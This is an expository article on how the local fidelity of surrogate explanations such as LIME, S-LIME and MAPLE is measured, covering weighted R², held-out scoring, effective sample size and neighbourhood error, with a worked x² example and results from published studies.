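# Metrics for the local fidelity of surrogate explanations

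## What a local surrogate is and what a fidelity score compares

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one near a single input, x₀. The complicated model, f, is called the black box and might be a neural network or a forest of several hundred decision trees. Explaining its predictions requires only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, not access to its inner workings. The surrogate, g, is usually linear, with one coefficient for each input feature. These coefficients explain one prediction, the output of f at x₀. A positive coefficient on a word or a table column means that the feature raises the output of f near x₀.

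That reading holds only to the extent that g behaves like f. Local fidelity is how closely g matches f near x₀, and a fidelity metric measures it as a number. The number is meaningful only once "near" and "closely" are defined, and existing metrics define them differently.

### How LIME builds a surrogate

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method assumes nothing about how f works internally.

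Many classifiers take in numbers that readers can't interpret, so LIME also describes each input as a list of ones and zeros. The list has one entry per word for a text, or one per super-pixel (a patch of adjoining pixels of similar colour) for an image. The input being explained is written x₀′ in this form, and it has a one for every part it contains. Changing a one to a zero deletes the word or paints the patch grey.

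1. Sample points. LIME chooses at random how many parts of x₀′ to keep, chooses that many at random, and switches off the rest. It repeats this N times.
2. Query f. LIME converts each on/off vector z′ back into an actual text or image z and records f(z), which for a classifier is usually the probability of one class.
3. Weight the points. Each sample receives the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x₀, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean for images) and σ is the kernel width. This function π is the proximity kernel. A small σ makes the weight fall off quickly with distance.
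4. Fit a sparse linear g. LIME first runs Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, to pick K features, and then fits the coefficients of those K by weighted least squares.
5. Read off the coefficients.

*LIME*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, uses the example of a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", that a decision tree classed as spam. The tree then scores five variations of the comment with words missing. The two that keep "channel!" get a spam probability of 0.99, and the three without it get 0.17. The chapter measures proximity as the share of words kept, which is simpler than the exponential kernel. A variation missing one of the seven words therefore has a weight of 0.86, and one missing three has a weight of 0.57. In the fitted surrogate, "channel!" has a large positive coefficient,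 while "visit" and the smiley have coefficients of zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues state the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x₀) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x₀) is the explanation that LIME returns. G is the family of models that count as readable, such as linear models or short decision trees. L measures how badly g approximates f in the region that π marks out, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for instance by its number of non-zero coefficients. For linear surrogates they take L to be the weighted squared error over the N samples:

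L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

In practice, the penalty Ω is infinite when g uses more than K features and zero otherwise, so it sets a hard cap on complexity instead of trading it off smoothly against L. The user picks K, and LIME looks for the surrogate with the smallest L that uses at most K features. The result is approximate because LIME uses a Lasso step in place of an exact search, which would be intractable.

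So the method already includes a measure of infidelity, L, but even the minimum of L can be large. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if f is strongly non-linear even close to x₀, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The on/off description can also fail. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of patches can't explain the label. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the faithfulness of g on the samples and showing the estimate to the user. The library that implements LIME returns such an estimate, an R².

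### Tables, and the default kernel width

A numerical column has no obvious "off" state. According to the LIME documentation's *lime package* page, the library by default cuts each numerical column into quartiles of the training data. A feature then counts as on when its sampled value lies in the same quartile as its value in x₀. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed this default version mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. For each column, LIME picks one of the four quartile bins with equal probability and then draws a value within that bin, so all the locality comes from the weights. Two inputs that share a bin in every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

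The documentation gives the default kernel width for tables as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. By default, the surrogate is fitted to 5,000 samples with ridge regression (least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients). Garreau and von Luxburg give the width as √(0.75d) for d columns, which is about 15 per cent larger; the documentation's formula is the one to follow. For images, the documentation gives a fixed width of 0.25. Nobody seems to have a justification for the 0.75. Molnar asks in his chapter where it comes from and finds no good way to choose a width.

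The default weighting makes the neighbourhood of x₀ only loosely local. Garreau and von Luxburg write the tabular weight as exp(−m/(2ν²)), where ν is the width and m is the number of columns in which the sample and x₀ fall into different bins. The default width is 0.75√d for d columns, so a sample that differs from x₀ in every column has a weight of exp(−1/(2 × 0.5625)), or about 0.41, whatever the number of columns. A sample that matches x₀ in every column has a weight of 1. With ten columns of four equally likely bins, the chance of such a match is 1 in 4¹⁰, or roughly one in a million, so a set of 5,000 samples is unlikely to contain one.

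If the user turns binning off, the library draws each numerical column from a normal distribution centred on that column's training mean, unless the user changes a separate setting to centre it on x₀.

### Accuracy, plausibility and stability are different properties

Accuracy compares a model f with the truth, whereas fidelity compares a surrogate g with f. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. Its accuracy was only 57.3 per cent on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. It then labelled new pictures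 "wolf" whenever they had snow or a light background at the bottom. A surrogate that gives most weight to the snow is faithful to this classifier, even though the classifier is bad. A fidelity score therefore needs no true labels, and a faithful surrogate of a wrong prediction must be wrong in the same way.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help people make better decisions, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but they would reveal nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg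 argue that faithfulness should not be tested by human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They use "fidelity" more narrowly, for how well an explanatory model mimics the original model's decisions, and this is the property the metrics measure.

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same f and x₀ produce different surrogates. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) call the explanations stable when repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results. They propose one index for whether the runs select the same features and another for whether the coefficients agree. *S-LIME* (2021) describes 100 runs of LIME on one prediction of a 500-tree random forest, in which only three features appeared consistently.

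A surrogate that ignored f and always returned the same coefficients would be perfectly stable but worthless, so neither stability nor fidelity guarantees the other. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a classifier of scanned documents, cutting each page into super-pixels with two standard algorithms, SLIC and Quickshift. With SLIC, the ranking of regions was much more consistent between runs than with Quickshift (an average rank correlation of 0.792 against 0.432), but the surrogate fitted less well (an R² of 0.218 against 0.389). The R² values need to be compared with some care, since a different segmentation gives the regression different features and a different number of them. Still, choosing by stability alone would have selected the segmentation with the poorer fit. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) distinguishes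 another property, regularity, which is the similarity between the explanation of x₀ and the explanations of nearby inputs.

### The four choices behind a score

Every fidelity score starts from pairs of outputs, one from f and one from g, at a set of points around x₀. Someone has to decide which points to use, what weight each carries, which outputs to compare, and how to combine the differences into one number. For scores that are plain averages, all four decisions appear in one expression:

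E[ w(z) · ℓ(f(z), g(z)) ] / E[ w(z) ]

E is the average over points z from the chosen distribution, w is the weight, and ℓ is the penalty when the two outputs disagree.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) prove in *S-LIME* (a different method from the 2021 S-LIME) that LIME's weighted loss is equivalent to an unweighted loss on another distribution. That distribution is the original one with the probability of each on/off vector multiplied by its kernel weight, then rescaled so that the total is one. It therefore makes sense to treat the sampling distribution and its weights as a single object, the neighbourhood. Narrowing the kernel and sampling closer to x₀ both change it.

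A fidelity score can compare predicted probabilities, the class labels that follow from them, or the changes in output when a feature changes. The choice matters most near a decision threshold. Suppose a classifier f predicts "yes" when its probability is above 0.5. If f gives 0.95 and the surrogate gives 0.80, the error is 0.15 but the labels agree. If f gives 0.51 and the surrogate gives 0.49, the labels differ even though the error is only 0.02.

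Fidelity scores usually average the differences, so a surrogate can score well overall but poorly on the inputs its explanation describes. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) makes this point about explanations that name a few features. A person reads such an explanation as a statement about inputs that share those features with x₀, but the average covers the whole neighbourhood, where most inputs may lack them.

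### Fitting and evaluation distributions

There are two neighbourhoods to choose. The fitting distribution supplies the weighted points used to train the surrogate g, and the evaluation distribution supplies the points on which the score compares g with the model f. LIME's built-in score uses the same samples for both, but the definition of fidelity doesn't require this.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) separate fitting from evaluation in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They fit the surrogate g first, then draw new points uniformly from a ball around x₀ and measure how well g reproduces the classes that f assigns to them. The ball is "purely used for evaluation", so its radius can vary while g stays the same. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) similarly generates 50,000 new points within a set radius of x₀, but compares predicted probabilities instead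 of classes.

Scoring g on points separate from those used to fit it requires extra queries to f. For a random forest, these take little time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Their explanations of a large image network took about ten minutes each, so a second set of samples would have added substantial time. The score on separate points can also differ considerably from the score on the fitting points, even though g is the same.

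### A worked example

A function of one variable is enough to try out every score by hand. Let the black box be f(x) = x² and the explained input x₀ = 1, where f(1) = 1. The points come uniformly from [1−r, 1+r] and have equal weight, so the radius r sets the size of the neighborhood, as the kernel width does in LIME. The surrogate g is a straight line in x, with no on/off coding.

Write u = x − 1 for the distance from the explained input, so that f = 1 + 2u + u². Over an interval symmetric around u = 0, the term u² has no linear trend, and the least-squares line simply replaces it by its average, which is r²/3. With enough sampled points the fit therefore settles on

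g(x) = 1 + r²/3 + 2(x − 1)

The coefficient, which a user would see as the explanation, is 2 for every r, the same as the slope of x² at x₀ = 1. The radius affects only the height of the line. With r = 1, the line passes through 4/3 at x₀, and as r shrinks it approaches the tangent. When the fitting and evaluation distributions have different radii, r_fit and r_eval denote them, and the r in the formula for g is r_fit.

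## Weighted R²: the score computed from the surrogate's own fit

The lime library returns one measure of fit with each explanation, the coefficient of determination R², computed with the proximity weights. For sampled points z₁, …, z_N with weights w₁, …, w_N it is

R² = 1 − [ Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² ] / [ Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − f̄)² ]

where f̄ = Σ wᵢ f(zᵢ) / Σ wᵢ is the weighted average of the black box's outputs. The numerator is the loss L that LIME minimises. The denominator is the loss of the best constant surrogate, a model that predicts f̄ everywhere and has no feature coefficients. R² is therefore the share of the constant model's squared error that the coefficients remove.

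R² is 1 when g matches f at every point with nonzero weight, 0 when g does no better than the constant, and negative when g does worse. It has no lower limit, because g can be arbitrarily far from f. If f gives the same output at every sampled point, the denominator is zero and R² is undefined.

A surrogate can't get a negative R² when it is scored on the same points and weights used to fit it. Least squares picks the line with the smallest error, and the flat line at height f̄ is one of the lines it can pick. Ridge regression, the library's default, can't give a negative R² either if it leaves the intercept unpenalised. The flat line has no slopes to penalise, so the fitted surrogate's error plus its penalty can't exceed the flat line's error. A negative R² in a published table therefore means that the scoring points or weights differed from those used for the fit.

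Dividing by the variance also removes the units. If f predicts house prices, switching from pounds to pence multiplies the squared error by 10,000 but leaves R² unchanged. This is a good reason to prefer R² when comparing explanations of different models, but the division also causes the main difficulty in interpreting the score.

### The score on x²

For f(x) = x², x₀ = 1 and r = 1, the fitted line is g(x) = 2x − 2/3 on the interval [0, 2]. With u = x − 1 as before, the gap between f and g for any radius is u² − r²/3. The average of u² over the interval is r²/3 and the average of u⁴ is r⁴/5, so the mean squared error is

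r⁴/5 − r⁴/9 = 4r⁴/45

The variance of f is the variance of the line, 4r²/3, plus this error. Hence

R² = (4r²/3) / (4r²/3 + 4r⁴/45) = 1 / (1 + r²/15)

At r = 1, R² is 15/16, or 0.94. It falls to 0.79 at r = 2 and rises to 0.9993 at r = 0.1.

Even with an R² of 0.94, the line is a third too high at the explained input x₀. The error there is slightly larger than the root-mean-square error over the interval, which is 0.30. A user can catch this by comparing f(x₀) with the surrogate's prediction at x₀, which the library also returns.

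If the explained input is instead x₀ = 0, where x² is at its minimum, the best line is flat by symmetry, at height r²/3. Its coefficient of 0 is the correct slope of x² at that point. The mean squared error is still 4r⁴/45, but here it equals the variance of f, so R² is 0 for every r. At r = 0.1, R² is still 0 even though the typical error is only 0.003, a hundred times smaller than in the example with an R² of 0.94.

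Between these two cases the score depends on the ratio of r to x₀. For any x₀ other than 0, the formula becomes R² = 1/(1 + r²/(15x₀²)). With r = 1, four explained inputs give:

| x₀ | Coefficient | Typical error | Variance of f | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.42 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.30 | 12.09 | 0.99 |

All four surrogates have the same error and the correct slope, but their R² ranges from 0 to 0.99 because R² measures the error relative to how much f varies in the neighbourhood. A low value may mean that g misses large changes in f, or that f hardly changes. The second case is harmless, and the explanation "no feature matters much here" may well be right. Telling the two cases apart requires the error or the variance of f. According to the LIME documentation, the fitting function returns neither, only the intercept,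 the coefficients, R² and the prediction at x₀.

### No held-out points

The same function takes one set of perturbed points, the black box's outputs for them, and their distances from x₀. It has no argument for a second set of points to score the surrogate on. A copy of the function in TensorWatch, a debugging toolkit, is also named *explain_instance_with_data()* and uses the same points, outputs and weights to choose the features, fit the regression and compute R².

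This score is optimistic because least squares fits the coefficients to the particular points drawn, including any chance patterns in them, which raises R². Suppose f returns 1 when an even number of parts is switched on and 0 otherwise, and each part is on or off with equal probability. No single part has a linear relation to the output, so the best linear surrogate has an R² of 0 over the whole distribution, but the R² computed from a finite sample will be higher. With p features and N equally weighted samples, outputs unrelated to the features still give an average R² of p/(N − 1).

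For ten features and the tabular default of 5,000 samples, the average chance R² is 0.002, which is negligible. It can be much higher for images. The documentation gives a default of 1,000 samples and a feature limit of 100,000, so in practice every super-pixel enters the regression. With 100 super-pixels, the average chance R² is about 0.10, and it rises to about 0.50 if the user cuts the sample to 200 because the network is slow. The ridge penalty lowers these figures somewhat. Feature selection raises chance R² above the formula's value for p = K, because LIME picks the K features that best fit the same samples used for the regression, and the formula ignores that search.

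The simplest remedy is to score the surrogate on samples held out of the fit. ELI5, a Python library described in the tutorial *TextExplainer*, has its own version of LIME for text. Its code splits the generated texts at random, fits the surrogate on 70 per cent of them and scores it on the other 30 per cent, using proximity weights in both steps. This needs no extra queries to f, but it leaves only 3,500 of the default 5,000 texts for the fit. ELI5 doesn't report R², because its surrogate is a classifier trained to reproduce the black box's probabilities. It reports the weighted share of texts on which the two models choose the same class, and the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical.

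One of the tutorial's examples shows how held-out scores can reveal that a surrogate lacks a feature it needs. The black box is an artificial classifier that assigns a class according to whether the text contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. A surrogate with only word features detects "medication" but cannot represent length. Its held-out agreement is 0.79 and its divergence is 0.33. Adding a feature for whether the length is odd or even raises the agreement to 1.0 and lowers the divergence to 0.025.

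Sample size also affects the score. To explain a classifier that works on fragments of words, the tutorial switches to deleting individual characters, which gives the surrogate far more features to fit. The held-out agreement is 0.56 with 5,000 texts and 0.86 with 50,000, so 5,000 were too few. An in-sample score would have been higher here, because a surrogate with many features and few samples is most able to fit chance patterns.

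Holding samples back doesn't fix a poor choice of neighbourhood, since the held-out texts come from the same generator. In another run, where ELI5's sampler changed no more than three characters, the agreement was 0.9993 but the divergence was 0.71. Nearly all of the altered texts stayed in the same class, so agreeing on the class was easy, and the surrogate learned little about how the probabilities change. The tutorial warns that scores can be high because the generated texts are too alike, and that a wrong assumption about the black box may be impossible to detect from the scores. The *LIME* page of ELI5's documentation adds that a high score can also be uninformative when the similarity measure gives most samples almost no weight, because the region being scored is then too small to be interesting.

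The first problem affects R² less than it affects class agreement. When every sampled text gets nearly the same output, the denominator of R² is small, so the surrogate scores well only if it tracks the small differences that remain. The second problem affects R² directly.

### The effective number of samples

A sample of 5,000 points may contain far less information than the number suggests if the kernel gives most of them negligible weight. Statisticians summarise this with the effective number of samples:

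n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each output has variance s², their weighted average has variance s² Σw²/(Σw)², which is s²/n_eff. This makes n_eff the number of equally weighted samples whose average would have the same variance. It is N when the weights are equal and close to 1 when one sample has almost all the weight.

If one point has weight 1 and 4,999 points each have weight 0.001, the weights add up to 5.999 and their squares to about 1.005, so the effective sample size n_eff is 35.99/1.005, or about 36. Reporting "5,000 samples" would be accurate but quite misleading.

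This pattern is realistic for LIME, because the explained input is the first sample and always has the maximum weight of 1. How much it dominates depends on the kernel width, and can change abruptly as the width changes. The table below gives averages for 5,000 samples, including x₀, calculated with Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the tabular weights with ten columns.

| Kernel width ν | Share of weight on x₀ | n_eff |
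|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (the default, 0.75√10) | 0.04% | 4,900 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 2,600 |
| 0.75 | 6% | 190 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.3 |

At the default kernel width, almost every sample contributes to the fit. Halving the width from 1 to 0.5 reduces the effective sample from 2,600 points to little more than the explained input, because random sampling in ten columns rarely produces a close neighbour. Only a few samples in 5,000 share eight or more of the ten bins with x₀, so a kernel that gives weight only to close neighbours leaves almost nothing to fit.

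In-sample R² becomes more optimistic as n_eff shrinks. If 36 samples shared all the weight equally, ten irrelevant features would produce an average R² of 10/35, or 0.29, compared with 0.002 for 5,000 equally weighted samples. With very uneven weights, p/(n_eff − 1) is only a rough guide, but it is better than the same formula with the nominal sample size.

### The collapse at small kernel widths

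In principle, a surrogate should fit better in a smaller neighbourhood, because a smooth function is closer to a straight line over a smaller region. In the worked example, R² at x₀ = 1 rises towards 1 as r shrinks. Gaudel and colleagues found in *S-LIME* that LIME often does the opposite. They trained a random forest on the UCI wine data, a small public table of wine measurements, and explained its predictions using tabular LIME with different kernel widths σ, with binning switched off and four features per explanation.

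Gaudel and colleagues found that, for one wine, the ranking of the features changed when the width σ went from 0.75 to 100, and all the coefficients were zero at σ = 0.1. They give 0.75 as the tabular default, omitting the factor of the square root of the number of columns. They also plotted R² against σ for this wine and one other. The surrogate never explained more than about 60 per cent of the variance of the forest's outputs, and R² did not always increase with σ. At the small-width end of the curves, the surrogate was a constant.

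They attribute this to LIME drawing its samples first, without regard to σ, and weighting them afterwards. With LIME's exponential kernel, a sample at distance 3 from x₀ has a weight of 0.999 when σ is 100 and about one ten-millionth when σ is 0.75. When σ is 0.1, the weight is exp(−900), which is too small for standard double precision and becomes exactly zero. The explained input is then the only training point with any influence, and a slope can't be estimated from a single point.

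The ridge penalty probably contributes as well. It adds a fixed multiple of the squared coefficients to the loss, and in the code copied by TensorWatch that multiple is 1. As the weights shrink, the data part of the loss shrinks but the penalty does not. For x² at x₀ = 1 with 5,000 equally weighted points, ridge regression returns a coefficient of 2S/(S + 1) instead of the correct value, 2. Here S = Σu², which is about 5,000r²/3.

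| r | Coefficient | In-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Ordinary least squares would give 2 in every row, with an R² of almost 1 in the last two. Down-weighting the points has the same effect as moving them closer, because both reduce S. Here f is almost perfectly straight near x₀, and the low scores come entirely from the penalty.

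Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of an online book on the limits of interpretation methods, ran a similar test on data where the right answer was known. The black box was a linear regression on three features with true coefficients of 4, −3 and 5. Any sufficiently large kernel width came close to these coefficients, but very small widths did not, even though the model was linear everywhere. With a piecewise linear black box, good widths lay between 0.1 and 0.7. Across 100 fits per width, the coefficients varied greatly at widths below 0.1 and drifted towards the average slope over the whole range at widths above 0.7.

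Kopper also warns of the opposite failure. If the width is extremely small, "local" refers to a single observation, and many surrogates fit it extremely well. In the wine study, small widths went with poor surrogates instead, but both can happen. If p + 1 or fewer samples have appreciable weight, an unpenalised linear surrogate with p features can generally pass through all of them, and its R² is 1 whatever f is. With a fixed ridge penalty, the coefficients and R² both go to zero as the width shrinks. Neither value reflects how f behaves near x₀, so an R² from a narrow kernel is hard to interpret without n_eff.

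*S-LIME* keeps n_eff equal to N at any width by drawing the samples at the scale of σ and weighting them equally. For tabular data, it draws them from a normal distribution centred on x₀ with standard deviation σ. For images, it fades each super-pixel partway to black instead of switching it off. As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of f, provided f is smooth. The method can't be used for text, because a word can't be partly present.

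Gaudel and colleagues compared LIME with the new method on several data sets, setting each method to the width that gave it the highest average R². For a logistic regression on Compas, a table of criminal defendants, LIME reached an R² of 0.42 and the new method 1.00. For ResNet, a deep network, on a set of astronomical light curves, they reached 0.44 and 0.87. Each method's R² is computed on its own neighbourhood, so part of these gains may come from a region that is easier to fit.

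The gain disappeared for some models built from decision trees. On Compas, a single tree scored 0.36 with LIME and 0.34 with the new method, and a random forest scored 0.30 with both. A tree's output is constant within each of its regions, so its gradient is zero near almost every input. With a small enough σ, equal weighting therefore also returns zero coefficients. These are the tree's true local slope, as in the flat-point case, whereas LIME's zeros would appear for any f because the samples have no weight. The tree's zeros are correct but of little use to someone who wants to know which features led to the prediction. Gaudel and colleagues suggest using a larger σ for such models, or a surrogate made of rules.

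### Average R² as "fidelity" in 2026

Researchers now commonly average the local R² over many test inputs and call the result fidelity. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, do this for neural networks that detect faults in power systems and predict the energy use of buildings. They define LIME's fidelity as the weighted R² on the neighbourhood samples, averaged over all test cases, and take a high value to mean that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. They describe LIME as working well for fault detection and badly for building energy, where the relation between building type and energy use is strongly non-linear.

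The fidelity figures in their results, between 0.985 and 1.000, are for a different method, SHAP, which divides each prediction into one contribution per feature. The formula is also one minus squared error over variance, but it compares f(x) with the sum of the contributions for x plus a baseline value. SHAP constructs its contributions so that this total equals f(x), so a score near 1 mostly confirms that the equality holds. It doesn't measure how f behaves at the points around x.

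*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* also averages R² over the test inputs, but without the weights. The surrogates are trained on weighted samples, but the score counts distant perturbed samples as much as near ones and can be negative. On eight tabular data sets, with a four-layer neural network as the black box, LIME's usual linear surrogate averaged between 0.243 (handwritten digit images in tabular form) and 0.886 (diabetes), with four of the eight averages below 0.4. The paper's own surrogate, a decision tree with softened splits, scored higher on seven of the data sets and lower on Ames house prices (0.713 against 0.865).

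Some of that advantage could be overfitting. The paper's definition of fidelity doesn't require separate test samples, and a flexible surrogate gains more than a straight line from being scored on its training points. A deep enough decision tree can reproduce every one of them.

Average R² is also hard to interpret, because the scores have different denominators. The four surrogates of x² in the first table average 0.68, although their errors are identical. Adding test inputs near 0 would lower the average, and adding inputs far from 0 would raise it, with no change in how well any line fits. Because R² has no lower limit, a few very poor fits can also dominate the average. In the *S-LIME* experiments, LIME's explanations of ResNet on FordA, a set of engine-noise recordings, had an average R² of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 1.05. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation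 above 0.5, so some recordings must have had negative scores, and the average of 0.10 describes few of them.

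## Agreement of predictions on points chosen by the evaluator

When the evaluator picks new points near x₀ after fitting, surrogates from different methods can be tested on the same points. Some metrics compare the outputs of f and g on these points, and others compare their class labels.

Papers use "fidelity" both for an error, where 0 is best, and for a rate of agreement, where 1 is best, so a reader needs to check the direction before comparing two tables. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on metrics for explanations, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and reported that the field has no standard protocol and no agreement on which metrics to use.

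### Error at one point and error over a neighbourhood

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define neighbourhood fidelity as the expected squared difference between g and f over a neighbourhood N of x₀:

NF(f, g, N) = E over z from N of [ (g(z) − f(z))² ]

This is an error, so lower is better. Their paper is mainly about training f so that its explanations do well on this measure, but the definition works for any black box. If N puts all its probability on x₀, only one term remains, and they call the result point fidelity:

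PF(f, g) = (g(x₀) − f(x₀))²

Both scores assume that a person can make sense of a change in a feature, such as a higher income. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) argue in a workshop paper of the same title that the difference between z and x₀ has no meaning for raw pixels, so there is no point in requiring an explanation to account for it.

Point fidelity measures how closely g reproduces the one prediction it is supposed to explain. The least-squares line fitted to x² on [0, 2] is 1/3 too high at x₀ = 1, so its point fidelity is (1/3)² = 1/9. Least squares balances the errors over the whole interval, so the line lies above the curve in the middle to reduce the shortfall at the two ends. LIME's procedure does not require g to match the model at the explained input.

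A perfect point fidelity, on the other hand, is very easy to get. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, give the example of a surrogate whose coefficients are all zero and whose constant term is f(x₀). Its point fidelity is exactly 0 for every black box and every input, and it gives the user no information about why f made the prediction. They therefore propose what they call the causal local explanation metric:

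E over x₀ and z of [ loss(g(z), f(z)) ], where g is the explanation of x₀ and z comes from a distribution centred on x₀

With squared error as the loss, this is neighbourhood fidelity averaged over the explained inputs. "Causal" here refers to the black box, not to the world that the data describe. The evaluator can change an input to the black box and see how the output changes, which is rarely possible in the world itself.

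Plumb and colleagues note that the constant surrogate can do arbitrarily badly on this metric, but this happens only if f changes enough within the neighbourhood. The table below scores four surrogates of x² at x₀ = 1. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of neighbourhood fidelity, with points drawn uniformly from the interval.

| Surrogate | Error at x₀ | RMSE on [0, 2] | RMSE on [0.9, 1.1] |
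|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line from [0, 2]: 2x − 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Tangent: 2x − 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| Constant: 1 | 0 | 1.24 | 0.12 |
| Reversed line: 3 − 2x | 0 | 2.35 | 0.23 |

On [0, 2], the constant's error is four times that of the least-squares line. On [0.9, 1.1], the constant's error is just over a third of the least-squares line's, even though the least-squares line has the correct slope and the constant has a slope of zero. The reversed line also has a smaller error than the least-squares line there, although it implies that raising x lowers the output.

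Mean squared error is the sum of the squared average gap between f and g and the variance of that gap. On the narrow interval, the least-squares line has an average gap of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.003, while the constant has an average gap of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.12. In a small neighbourhood, the line's height affects the total far more than its slope does, but the user reads the slope. An evaluator who cares about the coefficients should report the two parts separately.

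The workshop paper shows more generally that the expected squared error of the best linear surrogate can't exceed the variance of f in the neighbourhood, because a constant surrogate equal to the average of f already has that error. So where f barely changes, the error is small even if the explanation is poor. R² has the opposite weakness, since it can be 0 at a flat point where the error is tiny, so the two scores are best read together.

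A rapidly changing f is not necessarily hard to explain. Plumb, Perer and colleagues point out that a linear black box with large coefficients has a neighbourhood fidelity error near zero. Only the part of f that a linear surrogate can't fit contributes to this error.

### LIME and MAPLE under the neighbourhood score

In their 2018 paper, Plumb and colleagues used the metric to compare LIME with their own method, MAPLE. MAPLE trains a random forest to predict the black box's outputs and weights each training point by how often the trees put it in the same leaf as x₀. It then fits a linear regression with those weights. The user doesn't have to choose a kernel width, because the forest determines which points count as near.

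Plumb and colleagues explained a support vector regression on eight public tables, with every input column and the response scaled to a variance of 1. An RMSE of 0.2 therefore means an error of one fifth of the response's standard deviation. For each test input, they drew five points from a normal distribution centred on it, with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 in every feature. MAPLE had a lower error than LIME on seven of the eight tables, including the housing data (0.206 against 0.366). LIME had the lower error on the Crimes data (0.183 against 0.232), but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

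Plumb and colleagues then repeated the comparison with σ = 0.25. MAPLE was significantly better on four of the tables, and LIME on Communities, Crimes and Music, the three with the most features (103, 103 and 70). Plumb and colleagues consider 0.25 unreasonably large for a local explanation in high dimensions, because the samples cover about a sixth of a typical feature's range and, with more features, at least one is more likely to vary by more than that.

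That is a fair argument against a wide neighbourhood, but it also applies to the width they prefer. Noise of size σ in each of p features puts a typical sample at a distance of about σ√p from x₀. With σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.28 for a table with 8 features and 1.0 for the Crimes data, which has 103. The wider setting gives only 0.71 on the 8-feature table, so the narrower setting moves samples further from x₀ on the Crimes data than the wider one does there. Distances between data points also grow with the number of features, so the raw figures overstate the difference somewhat. Still, MAPLE's lead on the largest tables depends on the evaluator's choice of σ.

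### Testing an explanation on a neighbouring input

All the points so far were artificial. Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, report a score that uses only real inputs, generalized infidelity. For each test input xᵢ, the evaluator finds the closest other test input, takes the surrogate that explains that neighbour, and uses it to predict f(xᵢ). The score is the mean absolute error:

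GI = (1/T) Σ | f(xᵢ) − g₍ₙ₎(xᵢ) |

where T is the number of test inputs and g₍ₙ₎ is the surrogate built for the nearest neighbour of xᵢ. The score requires no sampling distribution, and no queries beyond the predictions for the test inputs themselves. Another score, known simply as infidelity, is a different thing: it compares changes in output under a perturbation.

Their black boxes are similarity models, which take two items, such as two sentences or two patients, and return the distance between them, so each input is a pair. They compared LIME and JSLIME, a variant for pairs of images, with two surrogates of their own that weight the squared differences between the two items' features. One also allows for interactions between features. On a set of sentence pairs, the surrogate with interactions had an error of 0.245 and the simpler one 0.257, compared with 0.321 for JSLIME and 0.462 for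 LIME. On medical expenditure data, the simpler surrogate had the lowest error, 0.140, and LIME the highest, 0.192.

On the Iris data, a small table of flower measurements, the errors ran from 0.676 for the surrogate with interactions to 1.208 for JSLIME. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute these errors partly to the size of the data set, which leaves few candidates for a close neighbour, and partly to a network that couldn't learn the similarity well from so few flowers. They also write that all the black-box outputs lie between 0 and 1. If so, a surrogate that answered 0.5 to every query would never be wrong by more than 0.5, so all four methods did worse than this constant. Their ranking is therefore weak evidence about which one explains the model.

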